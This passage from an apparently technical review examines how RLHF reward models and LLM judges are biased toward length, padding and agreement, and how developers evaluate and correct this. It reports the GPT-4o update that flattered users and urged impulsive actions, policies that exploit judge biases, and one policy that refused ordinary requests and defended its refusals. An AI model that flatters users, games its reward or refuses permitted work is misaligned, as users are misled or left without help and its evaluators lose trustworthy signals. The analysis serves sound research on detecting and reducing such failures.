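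Casper and colleagues think better methods could make reward models easier to evaluate, but they regard the fact that people can be misled as a fundamental limit of RLHF. They recommend combining safeguards that fail in different ways, and admit that such safeguards may be hard to find. They argue from how RLHF works and don't measure how strong the correlation is.

Two years later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the updated model was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

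The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

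Before release, the offline evaluations, covering areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests use measures like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. User approval was therefore part of the test, and it had also become part of the training signal. If users reward agreement, extra agreement would look like progress in the A/B test.

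No evaluation in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

The shared signal explains only part of the failure. The offline evaluations may have missed sycophancy simply because they didn't test for it, rather than because they favoured it. OpenAI also describes its diagnosis as an early assessment and gives no figures for the separate rewards, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That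 suggests another check, asking users weeks later whether the advice was any good.

### Matching the protocol

An evaluation can also resemble the training signal in the format of its judgements. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) came closest to testing this directly. Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo then gave the responses both *ratings* (each response scored alone, from 1 to 7) and *rankings* (two responses compared in both orders, with a tie if the verdict changed). Paid workers did both tasks for a sample of 500 pairs.

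For each pair, Bansal and colleagues compared the verdict implied by the two ratings with the direct one:

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| A tie under one protocol only | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

The protocols disagreed on 58.0% of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 59.4% for people (the paper's introduction swaps the two figures). Most of these disagreements involved a tie rather than opposite preferences. But when both protocols picked a winner, they picked different ones 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for people.

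Noise must account for some of the disagreement in the human data. Different workers supplied the ratings and the rankings, and even among the rankers, one worker agreed with the combined verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one side called a tie. Length doesn't seem to be responsible, since the responses that won direct comparisons were about as long as those that lost, both for people and for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Bansal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to annotators weighing qualities such as accuracy and density differently depending on whether they were asked to rate or rank.

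They then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new instructions, both models picked the best of 64 responses. People compared the chosen responses with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Under the ranking protocol, Alpaca's ordinary responses won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained model's choices won 39.2%, and the rankings-trained model's choices won 45.1%. The table shows the gains over ordinary responses under both protocols, in percentage points.

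| Reward model's training data | Gain when people rank | Gain when people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Rankings | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Training on rankings looked twice as good as training on ratings when people ranked the results, but no better when they rated them. The 0.7-point lead for ratings in the last column is far too small to be meaningful with 553 prompts, so it is best read as a tie. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator. The pattern also appeared when they converted the ratings into pairs before training, so the difference between the two training losses was probably not the cause.

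Ties could be a more mundane explanation. Ratings produce more ties, and each counts as half a win, which pulls every win rate towards 50% and shrinks the differences between policies. But this should also have shrunk the gain from training on ratings, and that gain barely changed.

A developer who both trained and evaluated with rankings would have reported an 11-point gain, most of which disappeared when the evaluation question changed. The policy had apparently improved in ways that matter when two answers are compared side by side, but these may not matter to users, who normally see one answer. Many chat benchmarks use pairwise comparison, so training with a pairwise judge may give a policy an advantage on them that its users don't notice.

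### When the judge is related to the training data

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a closer kind of resemblance. Developers often train a small model, the *student*, on answers written by a larger one, and then use a strong model to judge the student. *Preference leakage* is the inflation of the student's scores that arises when the judge is related to the model that wrote the answers. Li and colleagues distinguish three relationships:

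- The writer and the judge are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on that model's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B, the student, on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, so that the students wouldn't already have picked up another model's style. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the students against one another on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

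For two students i and j, let W(i, j) be the win rate that student i gets from the judge whose answers trained student j, and let A(i) be student i's average win rate over the two judges. The leakage score is

½ [ W(i, i) / A(i) + W(j, j) / A(j) ] − 1.

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. A real difference in quality between the students doesn't by itself raise the score, because both judges should favour the better one.

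With Mistral as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A score of 23.6% corresponds to each judge giving its own student about 62% of the wins. The pattern was similar for the Qwen students. The near-zero score doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased, because the score compares two judges and would also be near zero if both had the same taste and favoured the same student.

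More distant relationships between writer and judge produced smaller scores. All of these come from Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a second student, and most of the bias passed to the second student. The low score in the last row may be partly due to the judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because weaker judges give noisier verdicts, which can hide a bias.

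Most of these students learned by copying whole answers. When the large models supplied only preference labels and Li and colleagues trained with DPO, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. This result is the most relevant to reward models, and it suggests that labels carry far less of a judge's style than text does. But it comes from one student model and a single offline round. Reinforcement learning, which keeps generating and scoring new answers, could transfer more of that style.

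The judges favoured their students without recognising the students' answers. Asked to identify their own student's answers, they did about as well as guessing or worse, although a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Hiding authorship from the judge wouldn't solve the problem, because the judge responds to features of the text without recognising where they came from. Mathematical questions showed the least leakage, presumably because a definite answer leaves less room for the judge's preferences.

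### A judge from another company

Evaluating with a model from a different developer helps only if that model makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the second leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

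Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It reports that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Developers usually pick the most capable judge they can afford, which may also be the one whose errors overlap most with the training judge's.

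Kim and colleagues also measured how shared errors affect an evaluation by using one model as the judge and grading the others against its answers. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

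The comparison with random choice makes the overlap look somewhat worse than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three wrong options attract 80%, 10% and 10% of errors, two independent models that both answer wrongly will pick the same option 66% of the time. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with two indices.

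Their first index counts how often two models fail the same question, beyond what its difficulty would predict. They estimate difficulty from the failures of all the other models, and use it to predict each model's own chance of failing. If models i and j have failure probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, independent models would both fail with probability pᵢpⱼ. The index is the average over all questions of

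a(YᵢYⱼ − pᵢpⱼ),

where Y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and a is the share of the other models that answered correctly. Suppose two models each fail 10% of a set of easy questions. Independence predicts that both fail on 1% of them. If both fail on 4%, they probably have a blind spot in common. The weight a gives easy questions more influence, because a joint failure on a very hard question is unsurprising.

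The second index uses only questions that both models got wrong. It measures whether they chose the same wrong option more often than the popularity of each option would predict, and it gives more weight to less likely matches. Simulations of independent models show how large either index could be by chance.

Kuai and colleagues applied the method to 18 models from six families. They found significant dependence within and across families, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three companies. They then had three of the models judge answers to a separate set of questions. Judges were more likely to approve wrong answers from models with which they had high dependence, with rank correlations of 0.51 for the first index and 0.52 for the second. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46.

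These correlations are moderate and could partly reflect how often each model makes mistakes. The measure of over-approval is how much less often a judge's approval is right for one model than for models in general. That gap grows for any model that makes more mistakes, even if the judge treats all models alike. The first index also depends on the weight a. Without it, the correlation drops to 0.29, and to 0.03 on mathematics.

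Accounting for the dependence between judges did little to improve their combined accuracy. A majority vote of the three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and penalising dependence as well raised it only to 88.2%. The audit may be more useful for choosing an evaluator. It needs questions with known answers, so auditing two judges for a shared bias towards padding would require pairs of answers in which people clearly prefer the concise one. If both judges choose the padded answer together much more often than their separate error rates predict, neither is a good check on the other.

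The policy in Liu and colleagues' study that refused ordinary requests and defended its refusals still scored well when the judge, protocol and prompts all changed. It had learned from a Qwen judge that scored answers one at a time, yet it outscored several leading models on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs. GPT-4.1 had some connection to the training signal, because the Qwen judge had learned from GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model. But GPT-4.1 differed from the training judge in more ways than most second judges do.

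### When a shared judge is good enough

Using the same judge for training and evaluation can still be sensible. If evidence from outside the judge confirms the gain, the bias didn't produce all of it, and developers can reasonably use the judge to track progress between outside checks. Bansal and colleagues' results support this view, though they also support the worry about protocols. All their training labels came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, yet people found an improvement with both reward models and under both protocols.

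Some recent papers defend their judges much better than others. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used model judges for both the reward and the evaluation scores. To check the evaluation judge, the three authors rated the harmfulness of 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's rating. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect). It rated responses in two of the test environments as less harmful than they did, so they rely on it for changes over training and not for absolute levels. This is a good check because people rated outputs from all 11 models in the study. Its main weakness is that the raters used the same definitions as the judge and had a stake in the result.

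*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports its main evaluation with a DeepSeek judge and a second grading of the same responses by GPT-4.1. Under GPT-4.1, the paper's method still came first on all four benchmarks, ahead of a fixed-rubric method by between 3.4 and 13.0 points. A quirk peculiar to DeepSeek's judge is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though a preference common to both judges could still explain some of it.

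*Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) concludes that averaging several models effectively reduces bias, citing moderate agreement among judges from three companies and a strong correlation with human scores. The comparison with human scores is relevant evidence, but agreement among the judges is weak evidence about bias because they could share the same one, and averaging their scores does not remove any bias they share.

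Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that even a judge's agreement with people proves little when the human scores are themselves poor measurements. They compared three studies that tested judges against the human ratings in SummEval, a well-known collection of rated summaries. One study gave its judge a new definition of fluency, another gave none, and the third added a confusing phrase to the original definition, so the judges and the original raters hadn't answered quite the same question. They also warn that using model judges throughout training blurs the boundary between training and testing.

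Another problem with validating a judge on ordinary responses is that training favours the responses it overrates. Even Mahmoud and colleagues' strong verifier, which agreed closely with their reference panel before training, gave much undeserved credit during training. A judge's agreement with people is more informative when measured on the trained policy's answers, and still more informative when people compare those answers directly with the policy's earlier ones.

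A check is worth running if it could come out badly when the gain is only bias. By that standard, the common ones differ a good deal:

| Check | What a good result shows | How a false gain could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key or program | More answers are correct | Answers to open-ended questions got worse |
| Blind comparison by people | Readers prefer the new answers | People share the bias or miss the errors |
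| Test for one known bias | That behaviour hasn't spread | Training exploited a different bias |
| Second model as judge | The gain doesn't depend on one model | Both models have the same bias |
| Agreement among judges | The judges are consistent | Both models have the same bias |

A test for a known bias is probably the most useful for the effort, because developers can use the judge's weaknesses to decide what to look for. If the judge prefers padded answers, they can measure whether the policy's answers got longer without adding information. If it prefers agreement, they can ask the policy questions that contain a false belief and count how often it agrees. OpenAI had no such test in its release process in April 2025, though it could have built one without a new judge.

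Developers can afford blind comparisons by people if they save them for the end of training. In the example at the start, the new policy's true win rate was 43%. About 400 comparisons would be enough to detect a loss of that size four times out of five, provided the people comparing don't favour length themselves. If some of them also rated single answers, developers could check whether the result depends on the protocol.

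## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

Developers can correct a bias in the labels, in the reward model, during policy training, or in the evaluation afterwards. Most published corrections deal with length, which is easy to measure. They usually make answers shorter or weaken the link between length and reward. It is harder to show that the corrected reward tracks quality better. Several corrections have left a reward model with the opposite bias.

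### Changing the labels

Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference pairs by discarding some. They grouped the pairs by the difference in length between winner and loser, in steps of ten tokens. If the winner was about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would keep 200 of each. In a separate test, they added pairs that ranked a losing answer above a winning answer to a different prompt. These pairs teach relevance, because an answer to the wrong question should lose whatever its length.

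| Reward model's training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** original pairs | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Answers to other prompts added | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80.0% |
| **Correlation with length:** original pairs | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Answers to other prompts added | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

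On WebGPT, balancing removed the preference for length but also nearly everything else the reward model had learned, leaving its accuracy at 52.6%, where chance is 50%. Some of the lost accuracy came only from preferring length, since always choosing the longer answer is right on 55.7% of those pairs. Balancing succeeded only on Stack, where the policy trained on balanced labels wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy. On RLCD, the policy trained on balanced labels won only 44%. The added pairs did not lower accuracy on any dataset, but they removed only a third to a half of the correlation.

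Balancing can also overcorrect. In Moya and colleagues' analysis, length gets a positive weight when winners are longer than their lead in quality would predict. Balancing makes winners and losers equally long on average, so if longer answers tend to be better, winners end up shorter than their lead in quality would predict, and length gets a negative weight. The slightly negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack fit this explanation, but they are small enough that they could have other causes.

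*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) added pairs in which the more appealing answer is wrong. For some pairs, GPT-4 wrote a similar instruction and answered that instead, while the good answer to the original instruction came from a weaker model or an existing dataset. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. The researchers removed pairs that two existing judges both got right, which left 8,504 difficult ones.

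They used these pairs to retrain FsfairX, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues had tested for formatting bias. Its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 89.8%. On the hard chat questions it rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, but on the ordinary ones it fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. The researchers also tested the model on 80 trick examples they had assembled by hand. It got 14 of the 17 length examples right, up from 7, but only 7 of the 12 in which the wrong answer repeated a familiar piece of knowledge, down from 11. These counts are small, but they suggest that fixing one bias can worsen another.

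GPT-4 wrote about 88% of the losing answers, so a reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4's style instead of errors. Park and colleagues see some benefit in this, because other datasets favour that style too much. But they acknowledge that a collection of counter-examples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and recommend it only as a supplement to other data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a similar method on reward models whose training data already included OffsetBias. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. Average miscalibration, the rate of disagreement with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

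| Feature | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

The reward models improved only on vagueness and jargon. Before the correction, they favoured structured answers about as much as people did and sycophantic ones slightly less, so there was no excess to remove. The method still reduced both preferences because the feature appears only in losing answers in the new pairs. A reward model that fitted those pairs alone would penalise the feature without limit. Only the ordinary pairs limit the penalty, and nothing in the method makes it stop at the human level. Developers could avoid this by measuring human preferences first and leaving alone any feature on which the reward model already matches them.

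Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, varied length and content separately. When a reward model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite A at B's length while keeping its meaning. If the reward model usually preferred B to these rewrites, they concluded that it had chosen A for its length, and they added a training pair in which B beats the shortened A. They also added pairs in which an answer beats a version of the same length with worse content.

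With the retrained reward model, the policy's answers were about half as long. Its win rate against a small Llama 2 chatbot rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, or from 19.0% to 37.2% after a statistical adjustment for length. The rise in the unadjusted rate is good evidence that the answers improved, because a judge biased toward long answers would have favored the earlier, longer ones.

The reward model itself looks much weaker. It picked the better answer on RewardBench 50.6% of the time, compared with 48.6% for the original. On human-labelled pairs where the shorter answer had won, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is about chance. The correction therefore removed a strong preference for length, but these tests don't show that anything more useful replaced it. The policy may still have improved because the reward model was more accurate on the policy's own answers than on the benchmark's.

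### Changing the reward model

Other methods keep the labels and change how the reward model learns from them. ODIN (2024) gave the reward model two outputs, trained one to correlate with answer length and the other not to, and used only the second as the reward. Later researchers use it mainly as a baseline, with mixed results. Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on their own small model and found that it halved the policy's answer length but cut the adjusted win rate from 19.0% to 12.2%.

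ODIN measures length bias with a linear correlation. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, let the relation take any shape. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network f to predict its reward from length alone. Finally they train the reward model further on the loss

L = L(Bradley-Terry) + |ρ(r, f(ℓ))|,

where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the network's prediction. The two models take turns, eight steps each, so the small network keeps finding whatever length bias is left. In their reward models, the reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, sometimes falling slightly. A single penalty per word would be too weak for short answers or too strong for long ones.

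The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The win rates are against the policy before preference training, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the longer answer is better | 80.7% | 78.6% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy when the shorter answer is better | 56.9% | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| Policy's answer length after DPO | 254 tokens | 244 tokens | 174 tokens |
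| Policy's win rate after DPO | 61.7% | 63.2% | 67.3% |

Overall accuracy does not show the improvement, because the longer answer wins in 58% of the pairs, and a length bias raises accuracy on those. The win rate rose while the answers became shorter, as with Kim and colleagues' policy.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, compare whole distributions of rewards. They sort answers into M groups by length, or by some other feature that shouldn't matter, and add a penalty whenever the rewards in two groups are distributed differently:

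L = L(Bradley-Terry) + λ Σ MMD(Pₘ, Pₙ).

Here Pₘ is the distribution of rewards in group m, the sum runs over pairs of groups, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are the same. A second, conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred answers and rejected ones only with rejected ones, so it doesn't penalize a reward model simply because preferred answers are more often long.

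To test the method on sycophancy, the researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the simple penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. These figures are weak evidence about harmful agreement, because the user always suggested the correct answer, so agreeing was right, and the method only had to suppress a known phrase.

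The same paper shows that correcting a bias can reduce accuracy. The researchers trained models to classify film reviews, using data in which positive reviews always mentioned a particular topic, such as music. The conditional penalty reduced the bias most, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from 74% to 58%. The simple penalty left more of the bias but raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both penalties greatly improved accuracy, so developers can't assume that either is the safer choice.

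### Removing a direction

*One Bias After Another* describes a correction that needs no retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collect h for many padded solutions and for concise solutions to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that stands for padding. They then remove that direction from every new answer's representation:

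h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

The product p·h measures how far the representation points along p, and α sets how much of this to remove. With α = 1, nothing along p remains. If the last layer is a weighted sum with weights w, the corrected reward is

r′ = r − α(p·h)(p·w).

Suppose p·h is 3 for a padded answer and 1 for a concise one, and p·w is 0.5. Padding then raises the first answer's reward by 1.0 relative to the second's, and setting α = 1 removes all of that advantage. If the reward model penalises padding, p·w is negative and the same formula raises the padded answer's reward, so the developer doesn't need to know the direction of the bias in advance.

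That matters because recent reward models often penalise padding. The correction cut the rank correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067 in the old DeBERTa model, which favours long answers. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which had lost accuracy when correct solutions were padded, it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. Both changes count as successes, even though the second moved the correlation further from zero.

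The correction for hedging gave the most convincing result. After it, every reward model scored direct answers higher on questions it could answer correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions it got wrong. The researchers also removed the directions associated with stated confidence (low, medium or high) and checked whether the confidence each reward model favored matched its accuracy. At α = 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At α = 0.5, the Llama model's correlation didn't change. The full correction apparently removed useful information from the Llama model's preferences about confidence.

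With the length correction, general accuracy fell slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2, though the paper's statistical test was designed only to rule out a loss of five points. The benefit can also be small. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each mathematics question, the correction almost eliminated the correlation between length and reward, but the share of correct choices rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

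The method worked poorly on two biases, sycophancy and the preference for particular models' writing styles. Sycophancy is hard to correct because agreeing with the user is sometimes right. The AllenAI reward model favored the user's answer 99.6% of the time when it was correct and 58% of the time when it was wrong. Removing a direction for agreement lowered both rates, because a fixed direction is the same whether or not the user is right. A preference for a model's style probably has many sources that vary with the prompt, so no single direction captures it.

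### Changing the training

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and restrain the policy. Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty,

R′ = R + (1 − ℓ/N)s,

where N is a maximum length and s is the recent standard deviation of the rewards. An answer half as long as N gains half a standard deviation, and one of length N gains nothing. They also tried a KL penalty three times as strong, rescaling the rewards by their running average and spread, and dropping very long answers from training. The table shows answer length in tokens and the win rate against the standard PPO policy.

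| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length penalty | Training failed | Training failed | 72, 44% |
| Triple KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Long answers dropped | 127, 48% | Training failed | Training failed |

Rescaling on WebGPT gave the best trade-off, since it cut the answers almost in half and hardly changed the win rate. None of the methods worked well on all three datasets. The judges may have favored longer answers themselves, in which case the win rates would overstate how much shortening the answers hurt quality. Where training failed, the reward didn't rise, which suggests that a policy could do little to raise its score from these reward models except write longer answers.

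A stronger KL penalty limits useful changes along with harmful ones. With the earlier judge, who picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, tripling the penalty, which lowers k from 10 to 3.3, reduces the policy's share of long answers from 98% to 79%. But when two answers differ only in quality, by 0.2, the same change reduces the share of better answers from 88% to 66%.

A length penalty is more specific, but it can replace one problem with another. In the run by Lamparth and colleagues, the penalty made the policy more confident and less accurate.

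Shapira and colleagues asked how small a penalty on agreement could be and still stop training from increasing sycophancy. Agreement becomes more common when M₁, the average of e^(kr) among the starting policy's agreeing answers, exceeds M₀, the same average among its corrections. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies M₁ by e^(−kλ), so the two become equal when

λ = (1/k) ln(M₁ / M₀).

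If M₁ is already the smaller, λ is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, the one this penalty produces is closest to the result of ordinary training. The penalty doesn't change how the reward ranks agreeing answers against each other or corrections against each other, so training can still improve both.

The right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure. In the earlier example with rare but excellent corrections, the formula gives λ = 0.83 at k = 1 and 0.19 at k = 2. At k = 3 no penalty is needed, because those corrections already win.

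Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation, so a developer would use one value for all prompts that contain a false belief. A shared value limits agreement only on average, so agreement may still rise on some prompts. Either version also allows the policy to keep the faults it started with. If it endorsed mistakes 30% of the time before training, it can still do so at that rate afterward.

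The method also requires a detector that recognises agreement, and a way to tell which prompts contain a false belief. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement can be implicit, and that a policy trained against a detector may exploit its errors. This can happen even if the detector initially catches nine agreeing answers in ten. Suppose a policy corrects the user half the time, agrees plainly 45% of the time and agrees in a roundabout way 5% of the time. Both kinds of agreement have a reward lead of 0.405 over correction, but the detector misses roundabout agreement, so a penalty of that size applies only to plain agreement. At k = 10, roundabout agreement grows from 5% to 75% of answers, and total agreement rises from 50% to 87%.

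Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. It is still unknown whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### Adjusting the evaluation

Developers can also correct the score afterwards. Dubois and colleagues did this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which introduced the length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression to a judge's verdicts on a chatbot and a baseline. In simplified form it is

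P(chatbot wins) = σ(a + b·t(Δℓ) + c·d),

where Δℓ is the difference in length between the two answers, t is a function that limits the effect of very large differences, and d describes how hard the prompt is. The coefficient a represents the chatbot's general advantage. To get the adjusted win rate, they set Δℓ to zero, keep the other terms and average over the prompts. The result estimates how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

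Adjusting for length with a regression makes it harder to gain a high score by padding, but it also removes credit for length that readers wanted. Suppose each extra 100 words contains useful material worth 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the judge adds a bonus of 0.2 for the length itself. The regression can estimate only the total, 0.5, so the adjustment removes both. If a new policy writes 100 words more than the baseline and is otherwise equal, its raw win rate is 62% and its adjusted win rate is 50%. An unbiased judge would give 57%, so the raw rate overstates the improvement and the adjusted rate hides it completely.

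The adjustment corrects only for length, so a policy that has learned to use more bold text keeps that advantage. It also leaves the policy itself unchanged. If developers report both the adjusted and unadjusted rates along with the average length, readers can at least see how much the result depends on the adjustment.

### Refreshing the judge

All these corrections leave the reward model or judge fixed while the policy trains. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model fitted to the starting model's answers can go out of date as the policy changes. Collecting new labels on the current policy's answers addresses this problem.

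New labels on the policy's current answers can correct a reward model that relies on a shortcut, or on a confounded feature that no longer correlates with quality. For example, if the answers have grown so long that the judge finds them tedious, the judge will rate them lower, and the retrained reward model will stop favouring extra length beyond that length. New labels can't correct a bias in the judge, because the same bias will affect the new labels.

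New labels may also come too late. Once a policy writes only long answers, comparing them with each other gives little evidence about whether a short one would have been better. Developers would have to add some short answers to the comparisons. Another drawback is that rewards from successive versions of the reward model aren't directly comparable.

Updating a rubric during training can fix omissions that become visible only when a policy exploits them. If a policy starts adding advice about toast to every answer on boiling eggs, the next version of the rubric can penalise unrequested material. The DynamicRubric method did better than a fixed rubric. Updating a rubric still requires a way to decide which new criteria are improvements. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, a frozen judge trains the model that writes the rubrics, so the judge's preferences could still influence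 which criteria are kept.

When the policy judges itself, as in DeepSeek-V4, the bias can change from one round to the next. In a toy model, each round multiplies the judge's length bonus by a constant g. The bonus falls by more than half in seven rounds if g is 0.9, but more than doubles in eight if g is 1.1. Self-judging alone gives no reason to expect g to be below 1.

Now suppose each round also pulls the judge a fifth of the way towards outside labels whose own length bonus is b*:

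bₜ₊₁ = 0.8g·bₜ + 0.2b*.

With g = 1.1, the bonus settles at 1.67b*. If the outside labels are unbiased, the judge's bias disappears. Otherwise the loop enlarges theirs.

For Kimi K2, Moonshot used tasks with checkable answers as its outside source. These tasks can teach a judge to reject wrong answers, but they provide little guidance on how long an explanation should be, since a correct solution passes at 100 words or at 400. Continuing to train the judge can therefore remove biases that came from old data while letting others drift. One safeguard that takes little effort is to keep a fixed set of padded and concise answers with human labels, and have every new version of the judge choose between them. A change in how often it picks the padded answer would reveal the drift.

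### How much length do readers want?

Many of these methods treat zero correlation between length and reward as success. But if good answers tend to be longer, a perfect reward will correlate with length too. Forcing the correlation to zero then creates a penalty. Suppose quality q and length ℓ both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The simplest reward that keeps q and is uncorrelated with length is

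r = q − 0.5ℓ.

When two answers are equally good but one is one unit longer, this reward gives the longer one a 38% chance of being preferred, whereas a judge who cared only about quality would give it 50%. The method removed a legitimate correlation by creating a bias against length.

Zhao and colleagues raise this doubt about their own method, noting that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones and that some users explicitly ask for detail. They also describe a method by Bu and colleagues that adjusts the correction to the prompt, which is a step towards a better target.

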